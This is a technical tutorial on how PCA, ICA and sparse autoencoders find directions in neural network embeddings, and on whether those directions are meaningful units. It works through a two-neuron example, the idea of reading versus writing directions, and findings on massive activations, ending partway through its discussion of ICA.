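# PCA, ICA and NMF on neural network embeddings: what each method finds and whether its directions are real units

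## What would make a direction in an embedding space a meaningful unit?

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) break a large table of numbers into a shorter list of patterns. All three come from statistics and signal processing, and PCA dates from 1901. Researchers use them to look for order in the numbers inside artificial neural networks. Jeffrey Elman did this as early as 1991, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). He applied PCA to the internal states of a simple recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

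A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called the input's embedding, or in many papers its activation vector. The input may be a word, an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. All the embeddings from one layer have the same length d, so each is a point in a d-dimensional embedding space. Stacking n of them as rows gives an n × d data matrix X. For instance, Liu and Han (2026) recorded a million rows for each layer of three language models in *ICA Lens*.

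PCA, ICA and NMF each return directions in this space. Whether we can treat one of these directions as a real unit of the network, such as a direction for royalty or for formal language, depends on how the method produced it and what we want to use it for.

### Many dictionaries, one reconstruction

An invented network has only two neurons, whose outputs are the two entries of its embeddings. A recipe from a formal cookbook has the embedding (3, 1), a legal notice has (2, 2), and a text message about lunch has (1, 0). Suppose the network builds these embeddings from two properties, "about food" along the direction (1, 0) and "formal in tone" along (1, 1). The recipe then has a food value of 2 and a formality value of 1, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). The notice has a food value of 0 and a formality value of 2, and the message has a food value of 1 and a formality value of 0.

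In matrix form this is X = SD. Each row of S holds one input's scores, the amounts of food and formality, and each row of D holds one direction. D is called the dictionary, and a direction together with its scores on all the inputs is called a component. With real data, SD only approximates X, and most methods first subtract the average embedding from every row of X.

The trouble is that the same X has many such factorisations. For any invertible matrix B of the right size,

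SD = (SB)(B⁻¹D),

so SB can serve as the scores and B⁻¹D as the dictionary, and the product does not change at all. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) also rebuild all three embeddings exactly, with scores (2, 1), (2, 0) and (½, ½). So do the neurons' own axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the embeddings themselves as scores. All three dictionaries have zero error, and they give three different accounts of what the recipe is made of. When a method keeps fewer components than there are dimensions, the quality of the reconstruction can pick out the best plane or subspace, but it still cannot pick the axes within it.

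In ordinary attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, even the model's output does not determine the axes. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product, and therefore the model's output, unchanged, but it can change the keys' lengths and the angles between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that such angles are properties of a particular setting of the weights, not of the function the model computes.

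Reconstruction alone therefore cannot determine which directions to use. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain that analysts of brain recordings face the same problem and have to impose assumptions, and that different assumptions generally lead to different factorisations. PCA assumes that the directions are perpendicular and that each in turn captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. ICA assumes that the scores of different components are statistically independent. NMF assumes that every input is a sum of parts, with no negative entries in the scores or directions.

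These are guesses about how the world or the network is arranged. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) calls such guesses priors and lists ten, including sparsity, the assumption that only a small fraction of the possible factors matters for any one input. A wrong guess is hard to detect from the methods' output. For example, PCA returns perpendicular directions even if the network's own directions are not.

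### Why look for directions at all

A layer's neurons already provide one set of directions, one axis per neuron, and in some layers there is a reason to prefer it. When a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes play a different role in the computation from all other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. No such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

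Even in the favourable layers, single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The first neuron of the invented network is also polysemantic, since food and formality both raise its value.

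Bricken and colleagues also give a reason why training can favour such ambiguous neurons. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A but can only give each of the other three tokens a probability of one third after B, C or D, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has two equally likely tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69.

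So researchers turned from neurons to directions, which combine many neurons. This move rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in embedding space. Under this hypothesis, moving an embedding along the direction changes how much of the concept is present, and projecting the embedding onto it measures the amount. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an embedding h as the sum c₁ + … + cₙ, with one vector per concept. In what follows, a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents in this or a similar way. Many papers use the word for whatever a method returns, which assumes by definition that the network represents it, although that is the question in dispute.

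There is evidence for the hypothesis, but it is uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 2013 finding that in some word embeddings "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one. Stronger evidence comes from a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they predicted whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" instead, so the network did have a direction, but for a slightly different concept from the one people first thought of.

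The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false because some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because one can always treat a concept that fails as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, which seems right. Where the hypothesis holds, it gives us a reason to look for directions, but it doesn't show that PCA, ICA or NMF has found the right ones.

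### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more than d features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. For example, three features could be stored in a plane as directions 120 degrees apart. An embedding of length one along the first direction has a projection of 1 on that direction and −½ on each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the feature that is present. If two of the three features are present together, the projection on each is ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active at the same time.

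In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements, but they cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. We would expect polysemantic neurons if it were true, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the example of the four inputs shows.

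If superposition is common, a dictionary must be overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions. PCA and ordinary ICA cannot supply one, which is the main reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are popular. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a few active entries of an overcomplete dictionary. Its encoder computes the scores f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c), where Wₑ, b and c are learned. Its decoder then multiplies each direction by its score, sums the results and adds b. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion embeddings from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

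The sparsity penalty is another assumption that determines the axes. Mixing the scores with an arbitrary matrix B generally makes them less sparse, and Yao and colleagues note that only reorderings and sign flips always leave the penalty unchanged. The penalty does not guarantee that the SAE finds the network's own features. When many directions in a dictionary overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of them can produce the same embedding, and Barez and colleagues think strong overlap is likely in large language models.

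### Reading a score and writing it back

"The direction" of a component is ambiguous because it can mean the direction used to write the component into an embedding or the one used to read it out. These differ in the network with two neurons. Adding a multiple of (1, 0), the writing direction, puts more food into an embedding. Subtracting the second number from the first measures how much food the embedding already contains. This is a dot product with (1, −1), the reading direction, and it correctly gives 2 for the recipe, 0 for the legal notice and 1 for the message.

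Swapping the reading and writing directions causes errors. Reading with (1, 0) gives the legal notice a food score of 2, which is the recipe's true score. Writing with (1, −1) moves the recipe from (3, 1) to (4, 0), which raises its food score from 2 to 4 but also reduces its formality to zero.

The −1 in the reading direction for food cancels formality's contribution to the first neuron. If formality pointed along (0, 1), the reading direction for food would be (1, 0), the same as its writing direction. A reading direction thus depends on every other direction in the dictionary. For a square, invertible D, the scores are S = XD⁻¹, so the columns of D⁻¹ are the reading directions and the rows of D are the writing directions. If the rows of D are perpendicular and have length one, as in PCA, D⁻¹ is the transpose of D and the two sets coincide. ICA's directions are generally not perpendicular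 in the original space, so its reading and writing directions differ. NMF finds each input's scores by a constrained fit, so it has no fixed reading directions in this strict sense.

The example uses the same arithmetic as one from Haufe and colleagues, in which one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both channels weights of equal size, though only the first contains the signal. In another of their examples, two classes differ only on the first channel. That channel correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at 0.04, yet the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the class at 0.92. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place. For linear models, multiplying the weights by the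 covariance matrix of the data corrects this. Here it turns the weights (1, 2) into a vector along (1, 0), which correctly points to the first channel.

Liu and Han apply the distinction to language models. Their version of ICA produces a reading map and a writing map, which is the pseudoinverse of the reading map. They use the reading map to score tokens, collect top examples and label components, and the writing map to alter embeddings and compare ICA directions with those of SAEs. Reading and writing directions also change differently when only the units change. Doubling every value of the first neuron in the invented network changes the writing direction for food to (2, 0) and the reading direction to (½, −1). Yao and colleagues prove more generally that no conversion from reading to writing directions remains valid under every change of coordinates unless one first fixes an inner product,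 a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

A related mistake is to treat a successful linear classifier, or probe, as proof that a concept has a direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three properties that people call linear: a probe can tell two classes apart, a concept has a direction, and concepts combine by addition. A probe can succeed even if no single direction consistently moves an image's embedding from the first class to the second.

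### Five tests

Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Five narrower questions have answers we can check.

| Test | What it asks | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The data determine it | Do the data and the method's assumptions leave a single answer, up to sign, scale and order? | A proof of this property, called identifiability, or refits from other starting points |
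| People can name it | Does a short description predict which new inputs score high? | Accuracy of people who have the description, minus that of people who do not |
| It beats a null baseline | Does the result weaken where there is no learned structure to find? | The same analysis on random directions or an untrained network |
| It recurs | Does a matching direction turn up in another sample, training run or model? | Pairing the two sets of directions and measuring their similarity |
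| The model uses it | Does changing the score change the output as the name leads one to expect, and little else? | Removing the component, or steering, which means adding its direction while the model runs |

Barez and colleagues propose a comparable list for the whole field, which includes stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They discuss identifiability separately, as a worry about SAEs, and name missing baselines as a common fault in published work.

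Passing one test does not guarantee that a direction will pass the others. For example, PCA on a table of random numbers returns a definite set of axes, because in any finite sample some directions have slightly more variance than others by chance. The data completely determine those axes, but a second random table would give different ones, and the axes don't correspond to anything that could be named.

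An accurate name for a direction doesn't show that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, since a concept may be easy to read from an embedding even if later layers never use it. Names also need to be compared with a baseline, because people are good at finding a theme in any handful of examples.

Findings that look purely geometrical also need a baseline. Kiho Park and colleagues reported that independent concepts in a language model, such as gender and the choice between English and French, have perpendicular directions under a suitable inner product. Satvik Golechha and colleagues later pointed out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. They added that whitening, which rescales data so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated, can produce the same effect.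 The original observation was correct, but it was weak evidence about concepts. Beating a baseline is not enough by itself either. For example, a test that rejects the hypothesis that embeddings are Gaussian shows that they have some structure, but not whether that structure consists of concepts along directions.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the directions recur. A direction that appears in only one run may still have a real effect on the model. Directions can also recur for reasons that don't make them meaningful units. Two models trained on the same text learn from the same word frequencies, and an artefact of the method or preprocessing will recur wherever someone applies the same procedure.

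Evidence of use is the strongest of the five for many purposes, but a model's output can also respond to a direction that is not a unit. Adding (1, −1) to the recipe would change how the invented network handles food, but it would also reduce formality. A researcher who measured only food would call the experiment a success and miss the change in formality. Evidence of use also doesn't show that a direction is the only one controlling a behaviour. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models that controls whether the model refuses a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures, in other layers or with more than one dimension, may also control refusal.

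## What does PCA look for, and when are its axes arbitrary?

PCA returns the directions along which the embeddings vary most. It starts by subtracting the average embedding from every row of X, so that the cloud of points has its centre at the origin. It then forms the d × d covariance matrix

C = (1/n) XᵀX.

Each diagonal entry of C is the variance of one neuron, and each of the other entries measures how two neurons vary together. For a direction w of length one, an input's score is the dot product of its embedding with w, and the variance of the scores over all inputs is wᵀCw. The first component is the direction that maximizes this variance. The length of w has to be fixed because doubling w quadruples the variance, so there would otherwise be no maximum.

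A Lagrange multiplier λ, the method that *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses, builds the limit into the quantity to maximise:

wᵀCw − λ(wᵀw − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2Cw − 2λw = 0, or

Cw = λw.

An eigenvector of C is a vector w that C stretches without turning, so Cw = λw, where the stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue. If w has unit length, multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀCw = λ, so the variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second maximises the variance among directions perpendicular to the first, which makes it the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on. The scores of different components are uncorrelated.

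The first k components also reconstruct the embeddings with the smallest average squared error possible using k directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a centred embedding is the squared length of its projection onto these components plus the squared error. The total is fixed, so keeping the most variance leaves the least error. The average squared error is λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d, the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

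The embeddings of the invented network's three inputs average (2, 1), so the centred embeddings are (1, 0) for the recipe, (0, 1) for the legal notice and (−1, −1) for the message about lunch. The principal components point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue ⅓, so the first explains 75% of the variance. The first is also the direction along which the network writes formality, but its scores do not measure formality, because the recipe and the notice get the same score even though the notice is twice as formal. The second is the reading direction for food, up to scale, but adding it to an embedding also lowers formality. PCA uses the same direction for reading and writing, and the network's own writing directions are not perpendicular, so no component can match both the reading and the writing direction of a feature.

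### What means and covariances leave out

PCA uses only the mean and covariance matrix of the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show three sets of points in a plane that have the same principal components. The first is a single Gaussian cloud, which its mean and covariance describe completely, so PCA misses nothing. The second combines several Gaussian clouds, and PCA's perpendicular axes do not match the directions that generated them. The third traces the outline of a dinosaur. One number, the position along the outline, is enough to locate each point, but PCA returns two straight axes. Dyer and Kording also warn that smooth data can produce wave-shaped components.

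Variance is also a poor guide to what a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy and linear, the other hard and highly nonlinear. It classified new inputs perfectly on both, and its last step was the same kind of linear classification for each. But in the layer just before that step, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the order of the components partly reflects the order in which the network learned the properties.

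A plot of the leading principal components can also miss information in a language model's activations. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear probe distinguished inputs from two successive rounds of training. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components, which explained less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance.

### When the data fix the axes

If all the eigenvalues differ, the data determine every axis up to its sign. The sign is arbitrary because the data have the same variance along w and −w, so "high" and "low" scores can swap between runs. If two eigenvalues are equal, the variance is the same in every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors, so any perpendicular pair in that plane can serve as the axes.

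Exact ties almost never occur in real data, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Suppose that two uncorrelated coordinates have true variances of 1.00 and 0.98, and that a sample happens to show a covariance of 0.01 between them. The first axis then turns by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.00 − 0.98) = 1,

so θ is 22.5 degrees. A covariance of −0.01 would turn it as far the other way. An error of this size is typical for 10,000 independent Gaussian inputs, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so 10,000 of them carry less information than that. If the variances were 1.00 and 0.50, the same error would turn the axis by only about one degree.

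Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a general limit. Let C be the true covariance matrix, Ĉ the one computed from a sample, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ the largest error in the variance along any direction. The angle θⱼ between the true and the estimated j-th axis satisfies

sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The sine of the angle is at most twice the sampling error divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. In the example with eigenvalues 1.00 and 0.98, this limit is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which rules out no angle because a sine never exceeds 1. Since this is only an upper limit, an axis with a small gap can rotate a lot but won't necessarily do so.

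The same paper gives a version for the subspace spanned by several neighbouring components, where the only gaps that matter are the gaps in variance between the group and the other components. If a third coordinate has variance 0.20, the relevant gap for the first two components together is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. A sampling error of 0.01 can tilt their plane by only about two degrees, even though the axes within it may rotate almost freely.

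Climate scientists regularly see PCA components with similar variances change places, because they apply PCA to many simulations of the same atmosphere. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) examined two pressure patterns over the southern Pacific whose shares of the variance differ by about one percentage point in a reconstruction of past weather. In 17 sets of simulations, they found that the patterns changed places in 0% to 93% of runs, depending on the set, but they caution that these rates depend heavily on the sampling. Climate scientists often check for this problem with North's rule of thumb, which compares the gap between two eigenvalues with the sampling error of an eigenvalue, roughly λ√(2/n) for n independent observations. With λ = 1 and n = 10,000, the error is 0.014, so a gap of 0.02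 is too small to justify naming the two axes separately.

### What the leading components of embeddings contain

In embeddings, the components with the most variance have often had little to do with meaning. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. They found that all the word vectors shared a common offset, between one sixth and one half as long as the average word vector. After they subtracted it, about ten of the 300 components still had far more variance than the rest, and a word's scores on the top two correlated with how often the word occurs.

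They therefore removed the mean and roughly the top d/100 components, three for word2vec and two for GloVe. The usual practice is to keep the strongest components and discard the weakest. After the removal, the embeddings agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a few points or less. The discarded components reflected word frequency, which is a real property of language, but they hid the information about meaning.

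Context-dependent embeddings from language models have more extreme outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five neurons dominated cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) in the later layers of four models. In one layer of XLNet, a single neuron out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. These "rogue dimensions" responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Yet setting them to zero in the last layer of XLNet or GPT-2 barely changed the models' predictions.

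*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for later models. In the last layer of each of eight models, the researchers found between 4 and 38 neurons that had extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Setting 36 of them to zero in Pythia-12b cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing random neurons changed it by at most 0.1 points. When the researchers kept only those 36, the model predicted "the" for about 15,000 of 50,000 texts. These neurons make the model more likely to predict common words, which are a sensible default guess. In two of the eight models, however, removing them lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so an outlier's size alone does not show whether the model depends on it.

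Centring removes constants, so a neuron that is always large need not affect PCA, but a few tokens with enormous embeddings do. Suppose one token in 128 lies 50 times as far from the centre of the ordinary tokens as a typical ordinary token does, always in the same direction. These outliers contribute (1/128) × (127/128) × 50² ≈ 19 units of variance, against about 1 from all the ordinary tokens together. The first component then explains roughly 95% of the variance, but it does little more than separate one token in 128 from the others.

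Many language models come close to this. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) found that in an early layer of LLaMA2-7B, the embedding of a text's first token has an average length of 932, compared with 47 for an ordinary later token. Almost any word in first position has such a long embedding, as do some delimiters, such as the full stop. Across layers and texts, the directions of two such embeddings differ by only 3.1 degrees on average. Researchers call the extreme entries in these embeddings massive activations.

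Evidence is mixed on whether rare or common tokens have longer vectors in the embedding table, which supplies each token's starting vector. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports that length rises with frequency in seven such tables and falls in two, while *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.8-27B the typical length rises from 0.78 for rare tokens to 1.11 for common ones, then falls to 1.05 for the most common. These differences are tiny compared with those in LLaMA2-7B, which arise inside the network and depend largely on position.

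In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of a middle layer's variance the first principal component explains, then repeated the PCA without the suspect tokens. Special tokens are markers that the software adds, for example at the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
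| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and Llama, but not for the cases in the last two rows. When it isn't enough, excluding the tokens with the longest embeddings can work. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding the longest 0.8% lowered the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

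This makes "variance explained" a misleading measure of quality. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. A PCA that explained 99.9% of the variance with one component would have captured even less of what distinguishes ordinary tokens.

The dominant component does, however, reflect something the model uses. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that a very long embedding must produce a dominant direction in uncentred data. If its squared length is M and the squared lengths of all the other embeddings sum to R, the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. With M nine times R, that is 90%. When they blocked the step that lengthens the first token in Llama 3 8B, the dominant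 direction disappeared. So did the attention sink, the tendency of many attention heads to direct most of their attention to that token. The component's huge eigenvalue gap makes it the best-determined axis, but it contains almost no information about what a text means.

### Centring, scaling and normalising

PCA depends on variances, so any change to the data beforehand can change the components. Without centring, the leading direction tends to follow the average embedding. In the invented network, it lies within about two degrees of the mean, (2, 1), instead of along (1, 1). Centring is not enough when a minority of tokens lies far from the rest, because it doesn't change the distance between the two groups. This fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that subtracting the mean did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

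PCA's axes also depend on the units used for each neuron. If we double the first neuron's values, the direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) in the new units, but PCA returns about (3.3, 1) because the first neuron now has four times its former variance. Standardising, which divides each neuron's values by their standard deviation, removes this dependence. It worked most consistently in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, which measured agreement with human judgements of word similarity.

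The drawback of standardising is that it gives the neuron axes a special role. In the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, rotating the data before standardising would leave the information unchanged but could give different components. With only two neurons, PCA on standardised data returns (1, 1) and (1, −1) whenever the neurons are correlated at all, whatever the network represents.

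Whitening goes further and makes all the eigenvalues equal, so PCA has no reason to prefer any axis.

Normalising divides each embedding by its length. A token with an embedding of length 932 then counts no more than one with length 47, and a group that makes up one token in 128 can add at most about 0.03 to the total variance. Normalising also discards the lengths, which may carry information. The order of centring and normalising matters too, because normalised vectors generally do not average to zero, and centring them makes their lengths unequal again.

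Leaving out the long embeddings altogether has a different drawback, which is that the model then reconstructs them badly. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 without them, reconstruction of ordinary tokens improved slightly, but the squared error across all tokens was about 3.5 times the total variance, worse than always guessing the mean. They prefer an updated form of Mu and Viswanath's method, in which they remove the first component, train on the remainder and add the component back at the end. In Pythia-160M, this raised the share of the 50 most important directions that reappeared in a second training run from 4% to 86%. Removing up to 50 components instead of one left the figure between 74% and 90%, so nearly all of the problem came from a single direction.

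### A useful subspace with arbitrary axes

The best case for PCA does not require its axes to mean anything. Suppose that each embedding is a sum of k features, with k smaller than d, plus noise that has the same variance σ² in every direction. The covariance matrix is then

C = DᵀC_S D + σ²I,

where the rows of D are the features' directions, C_S is the covariance matrix of their scores and I is the identity matrix. A direction perpendicular to all k features has variance σ². As long as no feature is redundant, every direction in the subspace that they span has more. With enough data, the first k components therefore recover this subspace, whatever the angles between the features. The individual axes match the features only if the features are perpendicular and their scores uncorrelated, and even then only if their variances differ.

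Real examples suggest that such subspaces can be useful. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had language models play several hundred roles and averaged the embeddings for each role. Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among the roles. In Gemma 2 27B, the components were nearly identical before and after assistant training, which suggests that they don't just reflect one particular set of weights. However, both versions processed the same texts, which may explain some of the similarity.

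Individual axes can still be mixtures. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined ten components meant to capture sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, by computing which output tokens each direction favours. One end of the axes favoured words of analysis such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The other end favoured words of agreement such as "indeed", but also code fragments with no evident connection to sycophancy.

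The argument for the subspace rests on assumptions that may not hold. If superposition packs more than d features into a d-dimensional space, their directions may span all of it, leaving no smaller subspace to find. Features with little variance, like the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' network, may fall outside the first k components even when the model relies on them. The choice of k is also arbitrary if the eigenvalues decline smoothly, with no gap to mark a cutoff.

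PCA must also use the same k directions for every input. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders could choose a different set of 64 directions for each token, and they explained more of the variance outside the first component than PCA with 64 components did. They still left 12–33% of that variance unexplained.

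## What does ICA look for, and are its components independent?

ICA comes from the problem of separating mixed signals. Suppose two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on where everyone is standing. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain that the recordings can be enough to recover both voices without knowing the weights, as long as the voices are statistically independent. Two quantities are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other.

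With embeddings, the neurons take the place of the microphones and the inputs take the place of moments in time. The model for one embedding x is

x = As,

where s holds the values of the unknown sources for that input, and each column of the mixing matrix A is the direction along which one source writes. This is the factorisation X = SD again, with D as the transpose of A. What ICA adds is the assumption that the columns of S are independent.

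PCA's scores are only uncorrelated, which is a weaker property than independence. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to the second order, that is, on averages of products of two scores. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the difference with a pair of scores that equals (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. The correlation is zero, but the scores are dependent, because if one of them is 1 the other must be 0. If they were independent, the average of the product of their squares would equal the product of the averages of their squares, but the first is 0 and the second is ½ × ½ = ¼.

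### Whitening, then a rotation

ICA starts by centring and whitening the embeddings. We can double a source's scores and halve its direction without changing the embeddings, so we may assume that every source has variance one. We can then write the whitened embeddings as Z = SR, where S holds the source scores and R is a square matrix. Since the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one, the covariance matrix of Z is RᵀR. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For the 768-dimensional embeddings of GPT-2 Small, this reduces the number of values ICA has to find from 589,824 to 294,528.

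Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so ICA uses the shape of the distribution to choose the rotation. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of two sources is usually closer to Gaussian than either source. ICA therefore looks for the directions with the least Gaussian scores, which should each contain a single source.

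Excess kurtosis makes this argument concrete. For a centred score y with variance one, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution, and positive for a distribution with a sharp peak and heavy tails, such as the scores of a property that is absent from most tokens and strong in a few. If y = as₁ + bs₂ mixes two independent sources, with a² + b² = 1, then

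kurt(y) = a⁴ kurt(s₁) + b⁴ kurt(s₂).

If both sources have an excess kurtosis of 3, an equal mixture has 3 × (¼ + ¼) = 1.5.

In the invented network with two neurons, suppose that food and formality are independent across a large set of texts, each with variance one and excess kurtosis 3. After centring, the embeddings are (food + formality, formality). PCA followed by whitening gives two scores that each mix the two properties, with weights of about 0.53 and 0.85 in size. Each score has an excess kurtosis of 1.8. Rotating the axes by about 32 degrees separates food from formality and raises both excess kurtoses to 3. In the original space, the writing directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which PCA could not return as a pair because its directions are always perpendicular.

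The rotation leaves all lengths and angles in the whitened space unchanged, but it changes how much each component contributes to a cosine similarity. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) show this for whitened GloVe word embeddings in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. The cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485 with either PCA's or ICA's axes. A single ICA component, which they label "spectrum", contributes 0.296 of the 0.485, while PCA's axes split the similarity into many much smaller contributions.

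### How FastICA finds the rotation

Kurtosis is easy to analyse, but it depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme tokens can decide the result. A score of 10 contributes 10,000 to the sum, while a score of 1 contributes 1. FastICA, a widely used algorithm, can replace the fourth power with the function log cosh, which grows only linearly for large scores. The same scores then contribute 9.3 and 0.43. For scores with variance one, the average of log cosh still differs between a Gaussian distribution (about 0.375) and the heavy-tailed Laplace distribution (about 0.338).

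Liu and Han write the objective as

max (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ G((ZWᵀ)ᵢⱼ), subject to WWᵀ = I,

where each row of W is one direction in the whitened space and G is the log-cosh contrast. For heavy-tailed sources G has to be minus log cosh, since their average of log cosh is below the Gaussian value.

The algorithm improves a direction w step by step. As with PCA, a Lagrange multiplier keeps the length of w fixed, and at an optimum the average of z tanh(wᵀz) over all whitened embeddings z must be a multiple of w. (The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh.) Applying Newton's method to this condition, with a simplification that whitening makes reasonable, gives the fixed-point update

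w ← E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w,

where E stands for the average over inputs. FastICA then rescales w to length one and repeats. If we replaced tanh(u) with u, the first term would be w, the second would also be w, and the update would be zero. Whitening has used up everything that second-order statistics contain, so the algorithm needs a curved function to make progress.

The parallel version of FastICA finds all the components by updating every row of W and then making the rows perpendicular again, which stops two of them from converging to the same source. Unlike PCA, FastICA is not guaranteed to find the best solution. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists convergence to local optima and sensitivity to noise among ICA's practical problems.

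### When the answer is unique

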